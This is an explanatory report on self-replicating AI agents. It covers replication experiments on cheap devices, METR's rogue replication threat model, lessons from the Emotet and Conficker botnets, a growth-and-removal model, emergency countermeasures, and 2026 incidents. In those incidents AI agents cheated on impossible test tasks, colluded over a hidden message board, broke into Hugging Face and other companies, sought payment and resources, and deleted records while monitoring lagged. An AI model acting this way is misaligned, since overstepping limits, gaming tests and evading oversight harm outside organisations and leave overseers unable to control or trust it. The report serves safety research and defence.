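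Even on the local network, the boxes generated only 0.39 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives Anthropic's estimate that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours at this speed to get a model running on a new device. That is three to six days of continuous output, or roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. These times cover only the set-up, and the agent would also have to find the device, get into it and transfer the files.

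A conventional worm can start running on a new machine within seconds. A slower replicator could still spread if its copies lasted long enough, but it might never finish setting itself up on a device that its owner unplugs every night.

### What two million devices would add up to

To estimate the effect of a large outbreak, Anthropic used Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled together) that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. With 15 boxes running each copy, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Tom's Hardware reports that their combined output would equal that of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a processor common in data centres.

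That is very little computing power for two million devices. Renting 40 high-end processors would cost about $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give, and would be much easier for anyone able to pay.

But botnets do most of their damage through the number of devices they control. Their operators use them to send spam or flood a target with traffic, which takes little computing power on each device. A replicating botnet could do the same, and it would have no rental account for a provider to close.

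Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time, even at the fastest set-up speed. But the agents would work in parallel, so the threat is less remote than this figure makes it look. Going from one copy of Gemma to 133,000, each running on 15 boxes, takes about 17 doublings. If each group of 15 boxes could set up another in three to six days, this would take roughly seven to fifteen weeks. Any realistic outbreak would be slower, because this estimate assumes that no attempt fails, nobody removes a copy and there are always more vulnerable boxes within reach.

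### Unfamiliar hardware and inherited notes

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could get a model running and producing output on hardware it had not seen before. Qwen3.5-9B managed this on eight of nine types. They included Apple computers, a small Nvidia board and a PC with a gaming graphics card, but also powerful data-centre processors from Google and AMD. The result is good evidence that the model can adapt to different machines, but weaker evidence that it could do the same on devices such as smart ovens.

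The model did better when each generation left notes for the next on what had worked and what had not. Success rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives a range of 61% to 84% for the later generations, so 84% appears to be the best result rather than the typical one.

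At a 45% success rate, an agent needs an average of 2.2 attempts for each success, and at 84% it needs 1.2. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the notes cut the time for each new copy almost in half. In the Palisade experiments, by contrast, later generations did worse.

This improvement didn't require changing the model's weights. A population of copies could therefore get better at spreading without any retraining, though the copies could also pass on bad advice.

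### The eight-machine test

Another experiment tested the whole cycle, from finding a machine to spreading onward from it. It used eight rented cloud machines behind a firewall, set up to imitate Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

This rate is impressive, but two simplifications limit what it shows. The researchers set up every device to accept connections without a login, so the agent didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server, since it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device.

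GLM-5.2 therefore never copied itself. The outbreak depended on a server that the researchers controlled, and they could have ended it by switching that server off. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model could complete the cycle unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they didn't do so effectively.

Some real devices also have the kind of connection that was left open in the test. Centrum.cz reports that researchers at the security firm Synthient found it already open on some of the devices Kimwolf exploited when they left the factory. But standard Android has several layers of protection against this, and Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success.

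The Toronto worm and the two Anthropic experiments test different parts of the process:

| | Toronto worm | Television boxes | Eight-machine test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the directing model ran | On infected machines with a suitable processor, and at first on machines outside the network | No agent was spreading | On a separate server |
| Did the agent have to break in? | Yes, through planted weaknesses | No | No |
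| What it installed | The agent, plus the model where the hardware allowed | Nothing | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Main result | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines | 0.39 tokens a second | All eight machines in four of five trials |

None of these results shows a small model breaking into a cheap device, installing itself there and using that device to spread further. Together they make such a replicator plausible, but it would have to work on much slower hardware than any the Toronto team used for its model.

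### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman describe a remaining gap between the least capable model that can complete the cycle and the most capable model that cheap devices can run. GLM-5.2 sets the lower limit on capability, since it was the only open-weight model to pass. Its weights would fill the memory of more than 250 of the television boxes.

Anthropic estimated when models of up to 30 billion parameters would reach GLM-5.2's level by projecting forward their historical rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for general ability that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The projection put this by the end of 2026. The researchers call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

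A small model with GLM-5.2's score might still fail the test. In the Fudan experiments, success at replication correlated with general ability at 0.69, so general ability accounted for about half of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). A long installation may also depend on skills that a general index measures poorly, such as noticing an earlier mistake.

The forecast date for small models could also be too late. GLM-5.2 is the weakest open-weight model known to pass, but a somewhat weaker one that Anthropic did not test might pass too. A better harness could let even weaker models pass, as the Toronto results suggest.

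Speed would also remain a problem even if the forecast were met. A better model might finish the set-up in fewer tokens, but a 26-billion-parameter model on the same boxes would still produce only about 34,000 tokens a day.

On cheap hardware, a smaller model is faster but less reliable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home trial of a one-billion-parameter model on a single cheap board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the television boxes. It passed six of eight simple checks, but when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command anyway. The four-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the board's normal work. The trial was one evening's test with six prompts and did not involve replication.

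A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on the index would confirm the trend, but would not show that it could replicate. A better test would be to repeat the eight-machine experiment with the small model in charge, running on the devices it had taken over and facing ordinary security.

### Amodei's warning and the critics

The experiments followed a much broader warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2026, he said that within a year or sooner AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). A Russian news report, *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), says he gave a range of six to twelve months and estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

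The October results give some support to the word "persistent". A replicator spread over many homes would have no central point to switch off, provided it did not rely on an outside server as GLM-5.2 did. The results give much less support to "the entire internet", since even a botnet the size of Kimwolf would include well under 1% of the world's billions of computers. An agent that spread through data centres could be far more powerful, but Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate that.

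Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the October study altogether. In The Dispute Index's summary, he held that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

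Kurtzer is right that the study involved no hacking, which Anthropic left out on purpose because earlier work had covered it. He is also right that it did not show self-replication in the strict sense, because the model in charge installed a different model. His claim that the set-up guaranteed success is weaker, since every other open-weight model failed in it without GLM-5.2's direction. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. That seems fair, because small models can already complete many of the separate steps and mainly fail when they have to combine them.

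Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, as it sells access to closed models and is warning about open-weight ones. But it also published the limitations that its critics rely on. Anthropic's wider prediction is more speculative. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers as expecting many agents on all kinds of hardware, "including some that aren't under human control". They also say replication might take other forms, such as a model that breaks into data centres quickly or one that tricks people into paying for its computers.

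### Who would release the first one

People may well release the first replicators of this kind. In the scenario that Guan and colleagues tested, a human attacker launches the worm to infect as many machines as possible. The attacker needs no account with an AI company, so no company can refuse the request or cut off access. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing because the worm runs on the victims' hardware.

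A person could start such an outbreak with a model that has no tendency to escape on its own. Both teams set their agents to spread, so the experiments give no evidence that a small model would start by itself. Better alignment of the leading closed models would affect whether they tried to leave their developers' servers, but it would not prevent someone from setting a weaker open-weight model to spread.

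The agent's behaviour could matter more once the worm was spreading. The Toronto agent sometimes changed its code without instructions, and Anthropic's copies inherited advice that no person had written. After several generations, a replicator might do things that the person who launched it did not plan or want.

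## Whether a population of rogue agents could be found and shut down

In every replication experiment so far, the researchers could stop the agents by switching off machines they controlled. Nobody would have that power over agents that had spread to other people's computers. Stopping them would require finding the copies and then getting many companies, governments and computer owners to act.

METR described how such a population might arise in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 post by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. The post sets out a chain of events:

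1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control, because it escapes, somebody steals it or the developer publishes its weights.
2. Agents running on the model, with nobody in charge of them, earn money.
3. They spend the money on computing power.
4. They run more copies, which earn more money in turn.
5. They avoid shutdown by spreading across many hidden groups of computers.
6. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

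METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication of this kind. But several obstacles that agents could each overcome might together slow them so much that people removed copies faster than the agents made them.

### Income and competition

METR's income estimate starts from business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. Rogue agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

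At the prices Air and colleagues give, $200 million would rent roughly 2,900 to 4,600 pairs of high-end processors for a year. Each pair could hold one copy of the largest Qwen model in the Palisade experiments, which can serve several agents at once. Thousands of agents working day and night would make a formidable criminal organisation, though they would have far less computing power than a leading AI company.

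The 5% figure is the doubtful part. Human fraudsters already work in this market and can use AI models too, so rogue agents would have to take business from them or find new victims. More fraud would also lead banks to hold more suspicious payments and companies to confirm more of them by phone.

Agents could undercut human criminals only if they cost less to run. At the rents above, running a copy of the large Qwen model costs about $44,000 to $70,000 a year, which is more than a fraudster in many countries needs to live on. Running a smaller Qwen on a single processor costs about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. So an agent that pays for its own hardware is not obviously cheaper than a person, unless it works much faster. This may well change as capable models get smaller.

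Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can also freeze the agents' accounts, and a frozen account gives investigators a lead. Human criminals collect their money despite these controls, so agents of similar skill probably could too. But the controls would still reduce the agents' income, and their income limits how fast they can multiply.

Agents that take over other people's machines pay no rent and avoid most of these limits, but the owner of each machine may notice them.

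### Obtaining computers

An AI agent is not a legal entity and can't open an account itself, but METR judged that basic identity checks probably wouldn't stop capable agents from getting processors. It also estimated that consumer gaming cards made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running models, so the large cloud companies are not the only source.

Test results published since then are more favourable to defenders. Every model in the first RepliBench results failed the simulated identity check, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counted such checks as an obstacle. However, an agent that passes one check may be able to rent many machines through the same account, so a cloud provider also has to watch what its customers do afterwards. Once it has identified one rogue customer, it can search its records for others that behave the same way and close all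 their accounts.

An agent that also rents its model is even easier to stop. Everything it reads and writes passes through the provider's servers, and its copies share most of their instructions. A provider that recognised one copy could search other accounts for the same text and block all the matching accounts at once.

A rogue agent could remove this dependence by switching to an open-weight model, which nobody can withhold, but for now that usually means using a weaker model. An agent that escaped with a leading model's weights would avoid this trade-off, but Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

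### Finding the copies

No provider can refuse service to agents that run their own weights, so defenders have to find the machines they run on. Air and colleagues list visible signs that include large data transfers, busy processors, newly started model-serving software and network scanning. They also found that the agents had no fixed way of moving the weights and configured each replica differently, so defenders could not count on recognising a replica by the traces of its installation.

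The weights vary less, because each replica normally carries an exact copy of the same files. This does little to help identify replicas of an open-weight model, since many people hold those files legitimately. But a closed model's weights would be incriminating on any server its developer had not approved. An escaped leading model might be the most dangerous replicator and also the easiest to identify, if someone with access to the machine checked for its weights.

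METR doubted that authorities could remove agents that had divided themselves among many hidden clusters. After consulting specialists, it concluded that agents using known anonymity tools competently could probably keep most of the clusters hidden. Authorities would then need a separate investigation for each cluster, and agents on the clusters they missed could pay for replacements.

Early agents may not be that competent. In the 2026 experiments, many agents with full control of a machine failed to finish the installation. A failed copy only wastes time, but one mistake in hiding can expose a whole cluster. A cluster with a 1% chance of being exposed each day has a 97% chance of being exposed within a year. METR's argument could still hold, though, because such a cluster would have about 100 days on average to set up another.

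Defenders can also use AI. Agents that continuously read a company's records might find an intruder much sooner than human analysts, and defenders can usually get stronger models than those rogue agents run on. But better detection wouldn't authorize anyone to enter other people's computers and remove the rogue agents.

### Why METR gave the threshold low priority

METR nevertheless gave low priority to testing models against a dedicated threshold for rogue replication. There is a good case for this, because while rogue agents were struggling to survive, companies would be deliberately running far more AI systems, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research. A misaligned system doing such work could do more damage than a rogue agent, without having to hide.

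Rogue agents would also have to keep improving to remain important, while having only a small fraction of the companies' computing power and while people constantly tried to remove them. Developers have other reasons to guard the weights of a dangerous model, such as the threat of theft by criminals or another state, and much of that security would also make self-exfiltration harder.

Rogue agents could make a future emergency harder to manage. Suppose governments agreed to slow AI development because of evidence that models were misaligned. They could monitor companies, which have employees, offices and large data centres. Rogue agents that kept improving themselves would have no employees to report them and would not be party to the agreement. This would matter only if the agents could make real progress with the hardware they had, which is doubtful for early agents.

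### Two botnets

People have been trying to remove self-copying software for decades. The Emotet and Conficker botnets each infected more than a million computers, and defenders disrupted both, with very different results.

Emotet spread through waves of spam email, and its operators used it to install other software on the computers it infected. Trend Micro quotes a US Justice Department figure of more than 1.6 million infected computers. In January 2021, an international police operation took control of the servers that directed Emotet. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* describes how the police then used those servers to send every infected computer a command to uninstall the program. The command took effect at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock.

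Law enforcement's mass uninstall effectively wiped out the Emotet botnet, but it returned almost ten months after the January operation, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emotet Returns* reports that the new infections produced much the same network traffic as the old ones, apart from added encryption. The police had removed the copies but not the ability to make more. Rogue agents could likewise return after a shutdown if anyone who wanted to start again still had the weights and the harness.

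Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had just published a patch, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) traces what happened to the worm over nearly six years.

Each computer infected with Conficker tried 250 new internet addresses a day in search of instructions. Early in 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block all of these addresses before Conficker's owners could use them. Two small errors in March let the owners reach part of the botnet and install a new version, which tried 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April the owners used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software to nearly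 a million people, but the working group mostly succeeded in cutting them off, and they later abandoned the botnet.

The worm needed no instructions to keep spreading, so infections continued to rise until about the end of 2010. They then fell by a median of 37% a year across the 62 countries in the study. The Register (2010) reported an estimated six million infected PCs in August of that year. Four years of decline at the median rate would reduce six million to about 950,000, which fits Asghari and colleagues' finding that nearly a million machines remained infected six years after the takeover.

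| | Emotet | Conficker |
|---|---|---|
| How it spread | Spam email | A Windows flaw, later also USB devices and shared folders |
| Reported size | More than 1.6 million machines in all | About 6 million in August 2010 |
| How defenders disrupted it | Police seized the servers and sent an uninstall command | A working group took over or blocked the addresses it contacted |
| What remained | Almost nothing after 25 April 2021 | Nearly 1 million infected machines after six years |
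| Later course | A new campaign in November 2021 | A slow decline after its owners abandoned it |

By then Conficker's operators were no longer resisting, and a patch had existed from the start. The defenders could see many of the infected machines, because these kept contacting addresses the working group controlled. The obstacle was getting people to clean their machines. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored their warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

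Asghari and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly Conficker infections declined between countries with national anti-botnet centres and countries without them (p = 0.54). In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the vulnerable versions of Windows did. Internet providers may have decided that a botnet without owners was not worth the expense of cleaning up, although the infected machines were still open to other attacks. But infection rates were consistently low in Finland, which had run a national notification and clean-up system since 2005.

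A population of independent agents would resemble Conficker more than Emotet, because the police would have no central server from which to send an uninstall command. Cutting the agents off from whoever launched them might achieve even less than it did with Conficker, since they could keep planning on their own.

A rogue agent running on a large language model would be easier to notice than Conficker, a small program that mostly sat idle. The model occupies an expensive processor that other people want to use, so the processor's owner would investigate much sooner than the owner of an old home computer, or of a cheap household device taken over by a smaller replicator.

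### A simple model of growth and removal

A population's survival depends on how its rate of copying compares with its rate of removal. A birth-and-death model, which biologists use for small populations, makes this precise. It is only an illustration here, because nobody has measured either rate for rogue agents.

Suppose that each copy makes *b* further copies a day on average, that defenders remove each copy at a rate of *d* a day, and that the copies live or die independently. Let *q* be the chance that the whole line started by one copy eventually dies out. The next event in that copy's life is removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or the making of another copy, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After it makes another copy there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

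*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*, and the smaller is the probability of extinction. If *d* is at least as large as *b*, extinction is certain. Otherwise, its probability is *d*/*b* starting from one copy and (*d*/*b*)ⁿ starting from *n* copies.

| Removal rate, with *b* = 0.2 | Extinction from one copy | Extinction from ten copies |
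|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.10 | 50% | 0.1% |
| *d* = 0.15 | 75% | 5.6% |
| *d* = 0.20 | Certain | Certain |

With a single copy, defenders have an even chance of success at the lowest removal rate in the table, and a modest increase in that rate improves their chances considerably. With ten copies, the same increase still leaves them likely to fail, and success is certain only if the removal rate is as high as the copying rate. At *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, the average population doubles every seven days, so one copy could become ten if defenders are delayed by a few weeks.

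In the model, partial barriers can also combine to stop a population from growing. Suppose the copying rate *b* starts at 0.2 and the removal rate *d* is 0.1. If identity checks prevent 30% of new copies and frozen accounts prevent 30% of the rest, *b* falls to 0.098. Neither measure is enough alone, but together they bring *b* just below *d*, so the population will die out.

Even a shrinking population of rogue agents may take a long time to die out. If each agent copies itself at a rate *b* of 0.2 per day and is shut down at a rate *d* of 0.3 per day, the average population shrinks by about 10% a day, and 1,000 copies take about ten weeks to fall to about one. At the Conficker worm's median rate of decline, six million infections would take about 33 years to fall to one.

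Rogue agents could replicate faster or slower than defenders remove them. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If defenders found rogue copies at that speed and removed each one immediately, the daily removal rate *d* would be about 0.07, and each copy would have to make only one more every two weeks to keep the population from shrinking. Whether a copy could do that depends mostly on how long it would take to find each new target on the internet, which no experiment has measured.

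### Shared weaknesses and adaptation

The formula for *n* copies leaves out weaknesses that the copies share. If there is a 30% chance that defenders discover a weakness that lets them stop every copy, the chance of eliminating ten copies is at least 30%, rather than the 0.1% the formula gives. Copies of the Toronto worm shared weaknesses, as did copies of Emotet, which all took commands from the same servers.

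Rogue agents may have another weakness that human criminals don't. Investigators who recovered a working copy could run it repeatedly in a sealed environment to learn how it chooses machines, reacts to obstacles and spends money. Because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, the results would be a fair guide to what the other copies were doing. This is one reason to expect that defenders would learn a great deal from an early outbreak, even if they didn't end it at once.

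Adaptation makes a population harder to shut down. When Conficker's owners increased the number of addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day, defenders had 200 times as many to deal with. That change required people with access to the botnet, but an agent might revise its own methods, as the Toronto worm sometimes did. If different copies made different changes, a weakness they once shared might no longer affect them all.

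A population can become harder to remove even if no individual copy adapts. Suppose that 90 of 100 copies are easy to find and 10 are hard to find, and that new copies inherit this trait. Each copy makes an average of 0.2 new copies a day, while defenders remove easy copies at a daily rate of 30% and hard ones at 10%. The hard-to-find copies then grow in number while the others decline.

| Day | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total |
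|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| 20 | 12 | 74 | 86 |
| 30 | 4 | 201 | 205 |

For the first ten days, the defenders appear to be winning. By day 30 there are twice as many copies as at the start, and nearly all of them are hard to find. In a real outbreak, the defenders might not see this growth, because they could count only the copies they were removing.

Even with Conficker, infected machines were hard to count because the records listed internet addresses rather than machines, and many providers give the same machine a new address every day. Asghari and colleagues note that counts of addresses can be wrong by a factor of ten within days. Defenders would need much better information to declare a population of rogue agents extinct.

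An agent that adapts by changing its own software can break it, and copies that differ too much may lose the ability to work together. In the Palisade experiments, copies also became less successful over three generations. An early agent might therefore adapt too poorly to benefit, though it would be unwise to rely on that as models improve.

### Emergency measures and their costs

If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider drastic action. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes an AI that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat.

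| Measure | What it would require | Main cost | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | About 150 explosions to affect 10% of the world's land | Damage to electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Highly uncertain |
| Shutting down the internet | Control of network operators in many countries, or disconnection at a large number of sites | Disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services | Slower spread, but no copies removed |
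| AI tools that fight the rogue AI | Software that can spread and adapt while people keep control of it | A risk that the tools themselves get out of control | Speculative |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion induces high voltages in electronic equipment. One explosion would produce a strong enough field to damage equipment over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings weaken the effect, and a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold. The computers most likely to run a rogue AI could therefore survive a pulse that disabled the power grid, which people would need for their response. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

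Vermeer thinks the easiest part of the internet to target may be the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But if these servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and a capable AI might not need the names at all.

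Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough but much harder. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though much of it could probably find other routes. Even a complete shutdown would leave every copy of the agents in place, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

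Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool. One, which he calls digital vermin, would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, partly because governments could give them whole data centres, while a rogue AI would have only the machines it could take over. But a tool that hunts under tight human control may be too slow or too limited to win, and one with more freedom could become another rogue AI.

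Vermeer concludes that existing measures may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. His argument is convincing for that case, but it has little bearing on an early outbreak because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or separating one network from another. Those measures would be the natural choice against a few dozen weak agents, and they would cause very little disruption by comparison.

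Local measures depend on preparation, because the machines may be in many countries and belong to companies that have never dealt with one another. Vermeer recommends that governments agree on their plans before a crisis, so that they can act together quickly instead of taking drastic action alone. The Conficker working group had to agree on its plans while the worm was already spreading.

Governments would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible proved to be a key need in shaping the international response. A government that mistook rogue agents for another state's hackers might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to shut the agents down, and the agents could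 keep multiplying while the two governments argued.

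## Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 and how they were caught

METR's 2024 threat model covered agents that had already left their developers. In early 2026, METR examined the agents that AI companies were running on their own machines. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR published the results in May as its first *Frontier Risk Report*.

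METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective would. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings for February and March:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
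- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** Company monitoring varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitors could follow what they were doing.

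METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The "motive" in this conclusion is narrower than the word suggests. An agent that cheats to finish a task has a reason to use forbidden resources until the task is over, but no obvious reason to continue afterwards. The reassuring half of the conclusion also depends on somebody investigating, and it doesn't cover how long agents could go on breaking the rules before anyone looked.

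### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both safety organisations. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents took part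 in breaking into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The incident seems to have started with impossible tasks, which agents could pass only by cheating. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

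OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

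On either account, the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks and were not trying to survive. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, and several crashed or ended their own runs this way. This fits the view that models overstep their limits as a means of completing a task, and is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand still joined in. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and copies of one model would be expected to behave alike. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing the systems around it, and that such probing became more common as training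 went on.

### Two months of warnings

The attack took three days, but the behaviour behind it had been developing since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and the company's own account gives the dates.

| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not halt the work |
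| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
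| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Most of these were failures to interpret evidence correctly. Staff had the 27 June alert two weeks before the attack and correctly traced it to the agents. On 5 July they found and repaired a serious compromise, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents were working together.

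Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security signals. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. This is much faster than the ten-day median for detecting intrusions, though the attack was large and noisy. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because the material looked like an attack, so it used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later directed Anthropic's eight-machine test.

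Defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why. Activity was already falling when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents.

Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those login details after the intrusion into its systems. Tracing the attack took nine days from its start and depended on the two companies comparing their records.

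The alert that led to this discovery concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI itself. In the hours between the alert and the decision to stop the tests, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Over the following day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

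By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down every job using that family of research models. It later found another version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. The company took nine days after tracing the attack to find all of these models, even though it was searching its own computers, had a list of its own models and had a strong reason to look.

### Anthropic's four breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic says the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models could reach the internet without breaking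 out of anything.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Earlier, it had tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for registering an email address. It failed to pay and found a free alternative. Nobody had asked it to acquire resources, which is one of the main steps in autonomous replication. It tried to do so because it met an obstacle in an ordinary exercise.

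In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points.

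The fourth case came to light in August. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed a set of tests with internet access. In one of these tests, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. A reliable way to stop and ask for help, which the agents in the Shanghai experiments also lacked, might have prevented the incident.

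Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents as well as their number. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was simulated. It later decided that the models had been too ready to believe this. When it edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the agent's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Better isolation would have prevented all four breaches, but if the later explanation is right, it would also have hidden an alignment problem.

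### Crossing a boundary and persisting beyond it

All these agents crossed a boundary by acting on systems they had no permission to use. Persisting is a further step, in which an agent keeps running after its original run ends or after the people in charge try to stop it.

| Incident | Aim | Weights copied or replica left | Who noticed | How long it took | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
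| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | To learn how a test was scored, or find its answers | None reported | Hugging Face | About two days, and nine to identify the source | Many runs stopped, then Hugging Face cut off access |
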